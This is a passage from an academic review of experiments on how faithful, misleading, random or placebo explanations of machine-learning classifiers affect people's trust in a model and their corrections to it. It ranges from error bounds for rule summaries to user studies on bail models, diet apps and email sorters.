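$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[M(h(x),g(x))\bigr]+\lambda\,\Omega(g),$$

where $M$ penalises disagreement between model and rules, $\Omega$ measures how complicated the rules are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and simplicity.

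For a set of hepatitis records, one rule predicted death for patients aged 38.5 to 48.5 whose alkaline phosphatase, a liver enzyme, was above 73. A doctor can judge such a rule without looking at hundreds of patients, and most rule sets had 5 to 30 rules. In the skin clinic, a rule that classified every lesion with a patch as benign would make the fault obvious. Popordanoska and colleagues stress that displaying the rules would not be enough if the program still chose the examples, because it would still avoid cases that the model gets wrong with confidence.

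The summary exposes some faults better than others. The red clusters were easy to expose because the model's behaviour was simpler than the true pattern. A rule labelling a large area blue described the model well, and anyone who knew of a red point there had a counterexample. A model that has learned a small, odd exception is harder to summarise. If the exception affects 1% of cases, omitting it increases the disagreement by only 0.01, and the program will omit it whenever the penalty for an extra rule is larger than that.

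On the synthetic data, the method found most of the red clusters within 140 rounds. Its advantage in model quality mostly disappeared on real data. It had or tied for the best F1 on 8 of the 15 original datasets and 7 of the 15 modified ones. On one set of speech sounds, it reached an F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.71 for uncertainty sampling.

### The error bound

A user who works from rules can remove only the mistakes that the rules reveal. Let $h^*$ be the correct classifier and $g^*$ its summary in rules. The user compares the displayed rules $g$ with $g^*$, and Popordanoska and colleagues show what this implies for the model itself:

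$$L(h,h^*)\le L(h,g)+L(g,g^*)+L(g^*,h^*)\le L(g,g^*)+2\rho .$$

Each $L$ is the share of cases on which two classifiers disagree, and $\rho$ is the largest disagreement between a model of the chosen type and its summary. Once the user has corrected every visible mistake, $L(g,g^*)$ is zero and the model's error is at most $2\rho$. The factor is 2 because the rules simplify both the model and the truth.

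If each summary disagrees with its model on at most 5% of cases, the final error is at most 10%. At 20% disagreement, this bound rises to 40%, which is of little use. In the experiments, the rules usually matched the model with an F1 above 0.80. This suggests that the bound would often be loose, although F1 is not an error rate and cannot be put directly into the formula.

A further part of the result limits how many examples an ideal teacher needs. The expected number is at most

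$$\bigl(1+|S(g^*)|\log_2 2|X|\bigr)\Bigl(\ln|G|+\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\Bigr),$$

where $|S(g^*)|$ is the number of well-chosen examples that would single out the correct rules, $|X|$ the number of possible cases, $|G|$ the number of possible rule sets, and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. With 10 such examples, 1,024 cases, a million rule sets and a 5% chance of failure, the limit is about 1,870 examples, which is more than there are cases. The formula is therefore more useful for showing a trade-off than for planning. Simpler rules make $|G|$ smaller, so that teaching takes fewer examples, but they also increase $\rho$.

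### Costs of the remedy

Popordanoska and colleagues concede that reading a set of rules takes more effort than checking one prediction, and that computing the rules in every round takes time. They also concede that a summary may be too rough or that the user may misunderstand it, which brings back the problem of unfaithful explanations, this time for the whole model. They think the effort is justified when overestimating a bad model would have serious consequences.

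To reduce the burden, the program could update the old rules instead of computing new ones, restrict them to the cases that matter most, or start with coarse rules and let the user examine suspicious ones in more detail. It could also choose the examples itself most of the time and show the rules only at intervals, on request, or when the user's answers have stopped changing the model. Popordanoska and colleagues left this combination for future research.

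A labelled random sample would be a simpler safeguard. In the clinic, 100 random photographs would give an estimated error rate of about 20%, with a standard error of four points, so the doctor would see that the impression of 5% was wrong. That overall impression is what Popordanoska and colleagues' own formula measures. They rightly object that a held-out sample does not convey the same information as a summary of the model, since an error rate does not point to the patch. But a doctor who looked through the 20 or so errors would probably notice how many contained a patch. A sample of this size would not find errors as rare as missed hate speech.

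### Evidence from people

The users in both papers were programs with access to the correct labels. In the tests on real data, the program chose rule $i$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta m_i)$, where $m_i$ is one minus the rule's F1 and $\theta$ represents attentiveness. Between two rules with F1 scores of 0.5 and 0.6, it chose the worse one almost always at $\theta=100$, 73% of the time at $\theta=10$ and 52% at $\theta=1$. Less attentive simulated users taught the model nearly as well. But once the program chose a rule that made mistakes, it always submitted a real mistake with the correct label, so the simulation did not include users who misread a rule or accepted a false one. The experiments can show that the displayed examples were unrepresentative, but they did not measure anyone's trust in the model.

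People can find a classifier's confident mistakes when they are paid to look. Attenberg and colleagues asked online workers to submit web pages that would fool a classifier and paid up to 50 cents for each error, with the highest payments for errors the classifier made with the greatest confidence. For hate speech, the classifier got 27% of the submitted pages wrong, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly over its confidence scores. For adult content, it got more than 25% of the submitted pages wrong, compared with 16% of the sample. For a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier was 100% confident in its label. The workers saw the label for each page but no explanation.

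Vandenhof and Law showed workers rules as well as texts in an earlier experiment that closely resembles explanatory guided learning. Each rule approximated the classifier's confident predictions, for example that a film review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. Workers had to say whether the classifier had mislabelled the text. If it had not, they had to rewrite the text so that it still fitted the rule but had the opposite meaning. The score was the number of confident mistakes found, minus the cost of the workers' actions. It was higher than that of a purely algorithmic search by 67.5% on film reviews, 32.1% on food reviews and 68.5% on text messages.

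Workers who saw the rules did much better than workers who saw none on the food reviews and text messages, but not on the film reviews, where the rules had a precision of only 60.7%. This fits the error bound, since an inaccurate summary helps the user less. As in the simulations, the researchers had made confident mistakes more common, here by removing a cluster of texts from the training data.

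Neither experiment tested whether a flattering selection of examples changes what people think of a model. The closest evidence concerns agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. For *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), researchers showed people short clips of three agents and analysed the answers of 77 participants. They varied the selection of clips but kept the agents the same. They then compared the participants' ratings with the agents' records on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no match).

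Clips of the moments when an agent's prospects were best gave participants a fairly accurate idea of how far the strongest agent could get (0.27, where lower scores are better) but a very inaccurate idea of how far a weaker agent could get (0.95). When participants judged how much help the strongest agent needed, clips of moments when it was certain what to do scored 0.41, clips of uncertain moments scored 0.37, and an equal mixture scored 0.04. For the weaker agent, uncertain moments alone did as well as the mixture (0.20). No selection of clips gave a correct impression of the third agent, which could not cross the river. Participants could not correct the agents, and the clips did not include feature attributions.

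In a later study, people did make corrections. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had participants watch an agent collect coloured balls on a grid and correct its moves. A program then replaced the agent with whichever of several ready-made alternatives agreed best with the corrections, and this could make its play worse. Some participants received only a notice of the change. Others watched the old and new agents side by side on the same board, on a random board, or on the board where their scores differed most. The board with the greatest difference significantly improved people's ability to tell whether the update had helped or harmed, and it did most to counter their assumption that feedback always helps. (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, varied only the order in which errors appeared,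 so their experiments do not bear on selection.)

The most helpful board worked because it showed the difference that people had to judge, even though it was no more representative than a set of uncertain cases. The program could find this board because the game provides a true score for every agent on every board. A program in the skin clinic would need labelled photographs with patches to do the same, and uncertainty sampling never selects those for the doctor to label.

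## Experiments on trust in models with inaccurate explanations

To find out whether misleading explanations cause over-trust, researchers measure both stated trust, which is what people report when asked, and reliance, which is how they act, for instance whether they give up their own answer for the model's. The two measures do not always agree. Participants in the experiments below could not correct the model, so the results may not apply to people who can.

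### Random highlights on offensive tweets

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied a model's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations separately. They recruited 327 people online, of whom 286 gave usable answers, and asked them to play a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets. Each participant first labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same tweets again, presented as 15 "very similar" ones, while seeing a classifier's labels. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate, and its labels came with faithful highlights, random highlights or none. Each participant saw only one of these nine combinations.

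The highlights marked four words in each tweet. Faithful highlights marked the words that most influenced the classifier, and random highlights marked words chosen by chance. To test the highlights, the researchers deleted all the other words and ran the classifier again. It gave the same label as before at least 97% of the time with faithful highlights and 72% to 77% of the time with random ones. Guessing would give 50%, so even the random highlights carried some information.

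Papenmeier and colleagues measured stated trust with a 19-item questionnaire. They measured reliance as the share of opportunities in which people changed a correct label to the classifier's wrong one.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlights | Stated trust | Changed a correct label to the classifier's wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
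| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Accuracy affected stated trust more than the highlighted words did. At 76% accuracy, only random highlights lowered trust, but at 97%, both random and faithful highlights lowered it. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a classifier to reason as they do, so even a faithful list of statistically useful words disappoints them. Unfaithful explanations did not raise stated trust in any condition, which counts against any simple claim that they make people trust a model more.

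People who saw faithful highlights reported less trust in the 97% classifier than people who saw none, but they followed its wrong predictions six times as often. Random highlights may have had a similar but weaker effect. However, a classifier this accurate makes only about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each participant had about one chance to follow a wrong prediction. With about 32 people in each group, 6% is about two people and 17% is about five. The researchers call this measure of reliance ambiguous and highly variable.

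At 76% accuracy, random highlights seem to have made people more careful. They abandoned a wrong label that they shared with the classifier in 19% of cases, compared with 9% for faithful highlights and 5% for none. The unfaithful highlights also lowered stated trust.

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot fool users into trusting a bad classifier. But their bad classifier was a network trained on reversed labels, which got nearly every tweet wrong, and participants could spot its errors by judging the tweets themselves. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis cannot check a model this way, and errors are harder to notice in a model that is wrong only a fifth of the time.

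### Explanations that leave out race

Papenmeier and colleagues left explanations that look sensible but misrepresent the model for future research. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built such explanations for a model used to help judges make bail decisions, which predicts whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime after release.

The researchers first asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of 37 features a bail model should use. The students' top choices were race and gender for features to leave out, and previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court for relevant ones. The researchers then built a classifier out of if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students favoured. It was right in 83% of test cases.

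To explain the classifier, they adapted MUSE, a program that searches for a short set of if-then rules that matches a model's answers as often as possible. They removed every candidate rule that mentioned race or gender and added a reward for each favoured feature that appeared in the explanation. The resulting rules referred to jail terms and missed court dates and agreed with the classifier in 98.2% of test cases.

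Rules about the wrong features can match a model this closely because features are correlated. In an extreme example from the paper, two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. The model answers 1 when $x_2\ge 0$, and the explanation claims that it answers 1 when $x_1\ge 0$. The two agree on every case, but the explanation names a feature that the model ignores and omits the only one it uses. For less perfect correlations, Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that there are rules without the forbidden features that disagree with the model in at most

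$$L+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A$$

of cases. Here $L$ is the disagreement between the model and the best unrestricted rules. The restriction error $\epsilon_R$ is the disagreement between the model and the best substitute model that avoids the forbidden features. The last term, $\epsilon_A$, is the extra error from also banning those features from the explanation of the substitute. If the three values were 1%, 2% and 0.5%, the disagreement would be at most 5.5%. It is therefore easiest to hide a model's use of race where other features predict race well. Lakkaraju and Bastani call agreement with the model's answers "fidelity", but it is a weaker property than faithfulness, since it does not require the explanation to give the model's actual reasons.

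In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of three explanations. The researchers warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, and then asked each student whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Agreement with the classifier | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
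| An explanation with race, gender and the favoured features | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with only the favoured features | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that misleading explanations can increase trust by a factor of 9.8. This ratio compares students who saw the most flattering explanation (bottom row) with students who saw how the classifier worked (top row). Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment does not show how much a misleading one adds to the trust people would have had anyway. The ratio is also sensitive to a single answer. The percentages suggest groups of about ten, so 9.1% is probably one student out of eleven, and a second yes in that group would have halved the ratio. Even so, the gap between 10% and 70% or 88% is large enough to take seriously.

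Omitting race and gender from the explanation accounted for most of the effect on trust. Adding the favoured features had no visible effect when the explanation still showed race and gender, and students mostly cited race and gender as reasons for their answers. The six remaining students could query the model through MUSE, for example about how it treats defendants of different races, and only one of them would have deployed it.

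All these figures measure stated trust. The students did not use the model to make bail decisions or see its predictions for actual defendants.

### Why random errors and selective errors have different effects

Participants in both experiments could see whether an explanation looked reasonable but not whether it was faithful, so the two results need not conflict. A random highlight can fall on a word that obviously has nothing to do with offensiveness, which makes the classifier look unreliable. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their explanations around what their audience wanted, so participants had nothing to object to. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the random highlights were neither faithful nor plausible, and the bail rules were plausible but not faithful.

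The participants also had different evidence about the model. People who had just labelled the tweets could compare the classifier's answers with their own, while the law students had only the rules. An explanation probably matters most when people know little else about the model.

An experiment on image classification supports the view that people judge a model by how plausible its explanations seem. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that participants significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. The accuracy they had observed did not account for the underestimate. People can therefore trust a good model too little when its explanation seems implausible, even if the explanation faithfully describes an unfamiliar but effective way of deciding.

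Plausible explanations do not always lead people to rely on a model, however. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to decide whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers, and gave some of them plausible but unfaithful ("bogus") explanations. Participants tended to follow their own intuition, and those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none. The law students' task was different because they were approving a model for others to use, not giving up their own opinion about a song.

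The questionnaire that Teso and Kersting gave to 17 students also tested explanations that look wrong. Only the explanations differed between versions. They told the students the correct rule, that a picture is positive if its two top corners are white. In every version, the predictions were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. The table gives the share of "yes" answers to all three questions, including for a version without explanations.

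| Question | No explanations | Explanations settle on the correct pixels | Explanations never settle on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 77% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to test it on ten more pictures? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

Explanations that looked wrong more than halved the share of students who believed the system classified correctly, although its predictions had not changed. Teso and Kersting conclude that explanations "appropriately drive trust into the model". This conclusion holds only if the explanations were faithful. If they misrepresented a sound model, the students rejected it by mistake, and many would not have discovered their mistake, since only 41% wanted to see more predictions.

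The study was very small, and all the students came from one introductory deep learning course. Each student saw all three versions, so they could easily work out what the researchers had varied. They also knew the correct rule in advance, unlike a user looking for an unknown fault. Their answers measure only stated trust, because they never had to act on a prediction.

### Explanations that say nothing

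A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but no content. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". Papenmeier and colleagues add that the content of the reason mattered when the request was more demanding.

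Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea with a mock-up of a diet app and 30 people with a background in information technology. They planned meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, and ten saw placebos, such as a statement that the app needed some details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read how the app calculated calories and nutritional values, and how certain its results were.

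The median response to the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with placebo explanations and 5 with real ones. The choice of lunch measures reliance. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other two groups did. Placebos thus seem to have raised both stated trust and reliance.

With groups this small, a split of four to none would arise by chance about 9% of the time. One of the placebos also contained a substantive claim, that people would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason given is worthless, but the four people who chose the salad in this group explained that they wanted the best result for the mother.

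Random highlights lowered stated trust at medium accuracy, whereas placebos appeared to raise it, although neither gives people a real reason. One likely reason for the difference is that a placebo makes no specific claim about the model that people could think is false. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes two earlier studies with varying results. In one, placebos increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. In the other, they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. The paper also reports that people solving chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after receiving advice they could act on than after receiving placebos, so a placebo may teach people very little even when it increases trust.

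Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare explanations with a placebo as well as with no explanation. Neither Papenmeier and colleagues nor Lakkaraju and Bastani included a placebo group, so part of the effect of any explanation in their experiments may have come from its mere presence.

### Looking for a confounder that nobody has mentioned

The explanations in the experiments described so far were random, tailored or empty. Most users, however, see the output of an ordinary explanation method and do not know in advance what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, reproduced this situation with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before.

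The participants assessed models that identified dog breeds. The researchers had trained some of the models on pictures with a planted confounder, such as a text tag that accompanied one class. They counted a model as confounded if adding the confounder to other pictures changed its prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, and as sound if it did so for fewer than 10%. They warned half the participants about possible confounders. All participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), which is again a measure of stated trust. The table shows the median ratings.

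| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Confounded model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Confounded model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad is a feature attribution method that averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. TCAV estimates how much a prediction depends on a predefined concept, and the concepts here include the confounder. The last method shows the training examples that most affected a prediction.

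TCAV was the only explanation that led people to reject the confounded model, and it did so only when they had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when the confounder is unknown. This slightly understates how much the attributions helped, because people who saw them rated the confounded model one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions did not. But a rating of 3 shows only doubt, not its cause. That may be enough to delay deployment, but a user who wants to correct the model has to know which feature to mark.

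The researchers also measured false alarms. They added a tag to pictures, computed attribution maps for models that ignored it, and compared these maps with one that highlighted only the tag. On their scale, two unrelated images score close to 0, and scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity. The maps scored between 0.73 and 0.81 for dogs and between 0.41 and 0.63 for X-rays of hands and knees. Ordinary attribution methods can therefore highlight a tag that a model does not use, even when nobody intends to deceive. The scores may overstate the problem, because some of the similarity can come from areas that both maps leave dark.

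*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown confounders after all. It bases this on a computed score of how much the explanations of confounded and sound models differ. People may not notice a difference that a program can measure, so this does not contradict the experiment with people.

### False conclusions from accurate attributions

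People can also draw false conclusions from a correct explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people explanations of logistic regression models and decision trees, which are simple enough to guarantee that the explanations were faithful. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it showed to be true or false and one that it did not, for which the correct response was "cannot infer from the explanation".

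A chart of how the prediction changed with two features was the easiest to read, with 85% of participants correctly judging the statement that the explanation settled, compared with 68% for feature importance. But participants also over-interpreted these easy formats most readily. They recognised the limits of an explanation most often when it listed the smallest changes that would alter a prediction, and even then only 39% did so. Those who misread an explanation were more confident than those who saw what it left out.

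In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The explanations used SHAP, a feature attribution method, to show how much each feature had raised or lowered one applicant's score. Four of the nine assumed that these contributions also showed what would happen if a feature changed. One said of three features with negative contributions, "so their values were low and we need to increase them".

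That does not follow. Suppose that each loan lowers the score by one point, the average applicant has three loans and this applicant has five. The number of loans then contributes −2, and a sixth loan would lower the score further. In a system that lets users adjust how a model treats a feature, a user who made the same mistake could make a harmful correction even though the attribution was accurate.

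Showing the interviewees further explanations did not reliably correct their misunderstandings. Some took any apparent agreement between two explanations as proof of their original reading. The researchers therefore built a chatbot that tells users when a question goes beyond the explanation on the screen, and tested it with 316 people. One group saw only the explanation and a short note on its purpose. A second could question a chatbot that gave these warnings. A third had a chatbot that, after the warning, also showed a different explanation that could answer the question. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help, and for six of these the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

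With SHAP attributions and no chatbot, participants recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable questions. Warnings raised this to 49.7%, and warnings with a suitable second explanation raised it to 65.7%. For curves that show how a prediction changes as one feature varies, the figures were 16.4%, 34.3% and 60.6%.

The warnings clearly helped, though people who received only warnings still misjudged half or more of the unanswerable questions. For SHAP, scores on the answerable questions rose from 67.6% to about 80% with either chatbot, whereas they should have fallen if the chatbots had simply taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often. Extra practice is harder to rule out, because the chatbot groups had to ask at least ten questions and took about 16 minutes over the study, compared with 10 for the group without a chatbot. The two chatbot groups took almost equally long, so practice is less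 likely to explain the advantage of adding a second explanation.

These scores measure understanding, and the study did not test whether people who understood the limits of an attribution trusted the model less or relied on it differently. However, participants who received only warnings rated the SHAP attributions as significantly less detailed than participants without a chatbot did, although both groups had seen the same attributions.

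## Experiments with people who correct a model

The law students and the tweet reviewers could judge a model but not change it. People who can correct a model also see how it behaves after a correction, which may raise or lower their trust regardless of the explanation. None of the following experiments varied the faithfulness of explanations while people made corrections, so their evidence on misleading explanations is indirect.

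### Explanations that match the model

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) designed EluciDebug, the early email sorter, around explanations that are both sound and complete. A sound explanation contains nothing untrue about the model, and a complete one leaves out nothing important. A false alarm therefore makes an explanation unsound, and an omission makes it incomplete. They note that describing a neural network as if it were a decision tree makes an explanation less sound, while showing only 10 of a model's 10,000 features makes it less complete.

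They avoided most of this trade-off by choosing a simple model, a naive Bayes classifier that started with only ten words. It estimates the probability of word $n$ in folder $c$ as

$$\Pr(w_n\mid c)=\frac{p_{nc}+F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc}+\sum_x F_{xc}} .$$

Here $F_{nc}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages, and $p_{nc}$ is the number of virtual occurrences added to that count, normally one, so that no probability is zero. The sums run over all the words. To classify a message, the program multiplies the probabilities of its words for each folder, takes the size of the folder into account, and picks the folder with the higher result.

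The display has a bar for each word in each folder, and dragging a bar upwards increases $p_{nc}$. Suppose that "ice" occurs once in the hockey folder and once in the baseball folder, and that the denominator is 200 for both. The word then has a probability of 2/200 in each folder, so it doesn't affect the prediction. A user who adds four virtual occurrences for hockey raises its probability in the hockey folder to 6/204. If the folders are the same size and "ice" is the only word in a message that the model uses, the probability that the message is about hockey rises from 50% to 75%.

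As the user labels more messages, $F_{nc}$ grows, which would reduce the influence of a fixed $p_{nc}$. The program therefore increases $p_{nc}$ in proportion, so the correction keeps its influence. Arrows mark the numbers that a correction has raised or lowered, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has changed, so the user can see at once whether the correction worked. This is much harder to see with a heat map of a retrained network. The user can also undo any change to the words.

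Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. The program began with five labelled messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The table shows averages for each group. F1 combines precision and recall, as before.

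| | Explanations and word corrections | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Messages viewed | 151 | 296 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1, selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1 when the model could use every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |

On average, people in the first group removed 7.4 of the ten words the program first used as reasons and added 34.5 new ones. Each of their actions improved the model, on average, about twice as much as an action in the other group, which only labelled messages. This average favours people who take fewer actions, since later corrections tend to add less, but the labelling group never did better after an equal number of actions.

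Plain labelling did better in the bottom row, where Kulesza and colleagues retrained the models on every word in the labelled messages, because the larger number of labels outweighed the better-aimed corrections. They suspect that the word controls drew people away from labelling, and three participants with the full program labelled nothing. Even a sound explanation can therefore lead users to spend their effort on the less useful kind of correction when labelling is quick and easy.

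People who had used the full program also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. Participants saw three training messages about swimming and tennis, and had to say how the program would classify 12 new messages and why. But only the group that had used the full program received a list of important words with the test, like the one in the program. Some of the 52% may come from reading that list rather than from understanding the model better.

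The two versions differed in both explanations and word corrections, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It shows what people can do when the display matches the model. Kulesza and colleagues also cite earlier work in which users distrusted the least sound explanations and paid less attention to them. Such distrust would limit the harm from a misleading explanation, but only if people can recognise it as unsound.

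### Frustration with a weak model

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability*, separated the effect of explanations from that of the chance to respond. They ran two experiments with 180 people each, again with a naive Bayes classifier and messages about hockey or baseball. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email and had to decide whether the model would help. Half saw the three words in each message that most affected the model's label. A third of participants could give no feedback, a third could confirm or correct the label, and a third could name three words the model should use.

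In the first experiment, the model had learned from only 16 messages and was 76.5% accurate. The table shows the share of participants who agreed that they would feel frustrated using the model.

| | No feedback | Correct the label | Name important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

People who saw explanations but could not respond were the most frustrated. Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that explanations reveal faults that people then want to fix. But explanations also raised frustration among people who could respond, by 35 percentage points for those who could correct labels and 25 for those who could name words, compared with 23 for those who could do neither. In the statistical tests, explanations raised frustration and being able to give feedback reduced it, with no significant interaction between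 the two. Explanations also lowered trust, while being able to give feedback raised it.

The participants' comments suggest that the model's quality bothered them more than their own lack of influence. One complained that the model often failed to highlight the best words. Participants who saw explanations were more likely to call the model "not good enough" than those who did not. The published shares, 81% with explanations and 26% without, do not fit the overall figure of 40%, so only the direction of the difference is reliable. Explanations that truthfully showed a poor model's flaws thus lowered trust in it. An explanation that hid the poorly chosen words might have made people less frustrated but left them trusting the model more than it deserved, as happened with the bail rules.

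Smith-Renner and colleagues describe their explanations as simple and truthful, but the explanations did not quite match the classifier. The program ranked words by the difference between their probabilities in the two classes, whereas a naive Bayes classifier multiplies probabilities, so the ratio determines a word's influence. For example, a word with probabilities of 0.020 and 0.015 has a larger difference than one with 0.003 and 0.0005, so the program would highlight it first. But the first word shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.33, and the second by a factor of 6. Some participants who complained about the highlighted words may therefore have been objecting partly to the explanation method.

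The second experiment used a model that was trained on 200 messages and was 94.4% accurate. Frustration was lower overall than in the first experiment, and neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected it. Trust depended on the combination of explanations and feedback. People who were asked for important words without seeing the model's own trusted the model less than people who got neither explanations nor a request for feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that users may not want to give detailed feedback unless they understand why the model needs it.

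### Corrections that follow the highlights

Smith-Renner and colleagues applied participants' feedback to the models only after the experiments, to measure its effect on accuracy. They raised the weight of each word a participant had named by 20% for the class the participant chose and lowered it by 20% for the other class. This raised the weak model's accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, compared with 7.1 points for corrected labels. The strong model gained 1.4 and 0.7 points, respectively.

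Seeing an explanation changed these gains by less than 0.2 points in both experiments, but it did influence which words people chose. When people saw the weak model's top three words highlighted, 28% of the words they named were among those three, compared with 21% when they did not. With the strong model, the figures were 52% and 40%.

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that what an explanation shows can influence how people correct a model. Some of the extra overlap may be harmless, because a highlight can remind people of a good word they would have overlooked. But if the explanation highlighted a word that the model did not use and that was irrelevant to the sport, the same tendency could lead people to recommend it. Raising a word's weight by 20% in one class and lowering it by 20% in the other changes the ratio of the weights by a factor of 1.5, so each such mistake would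 make the model rely moderately strongly on a word it had not used before. However, people might reject an obviously irrelevant word, and the experiment did not plant any irrelevant words in the explanations.

The researchers also asked people whether they expected the model to change. Among those who had given feedback to the weak model, 82% thought it would now correctly classify a message it had previously got wrong. Among those who had given none, 53% thought so, and some explained that the program would learn from its mistakes. The chance to give feedback therefore raised the share by 29 percentage points. A user who reports that corrections are working may have seen evidence of this, or may simply assume that such programs improve with use.

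People who had named important words for the weak model also judged it less accurate than did people who had given no feedback, even though feedback raised trust. Other experiments have found a similar drop in perceived accuracy, but trust fell as well.

### Corrections that have no effect

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan told 153 people that they were reviewing a program that finds human faces (*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, 2020). The program did not exist. The researchers had drawn the boxes marking the faces themselves, and in 18 of the 90 pictures they had boxed something that was not a face or left a face unboxed.

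Every participant said whether the program had marked each picture correctly. In half of the conditions, they also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers told these participants that the program would learn from their corrections after each round of 30 pictures, and made them wait 45 seconds for the supposed update. The other participants were told that their answers would go to the researchers. Separately, the program's scripted accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%, depending on the condition.

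People who made corrections trusted the program less than people who did not (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01) and thought it less accurate (F(1,147) = 6.99, p < 0.01). Both effects were small, accounting for about 5% and 3.5% of the variation by the researchers' measure. Neither effect depended on whether the program seemed to improve, although people noticed the changes in accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected an improving program to gain the trust of people who corrected it. They suspect that fixing errors made them easier to remember, and add that people may have found the task a nuisance.

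Nothing participants did could affect the next round, so the setting resembles a false alarm that leads to a correction with no effect on the model. Those who had made corrections rated how much they agreed that the system correctly used the information they entered, which is close to a measure of their sense of control. Agreement was higher when accuracy rose than when it stayed the same. People evidently gave their corrections some credit for an improvement that the researchers had scripted.

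But those whose program got worse did not differ significantly from either of the other two groups. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that these people had made the most corrections in the last round, and that remembering this recent work made them feel that the program was using it. If so, users can get a sense of control from the effort of correcting as well as from its results, and those whose model is getting worse may be slow to notice that their corrections do nothing.

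### Separating the correction from the promise of an update

The 2020 experiment compared people who corrected the program and expected it to update with people who did neither. A follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), separated these two factors in the first of its three experiments. Some participants only judged whether each picture was right, and others also corrected the boxes. Within each group, the researchers told some participants that the program would update after every round and others that their answers were for quality control. The program's scripted accuracy was always 80%.

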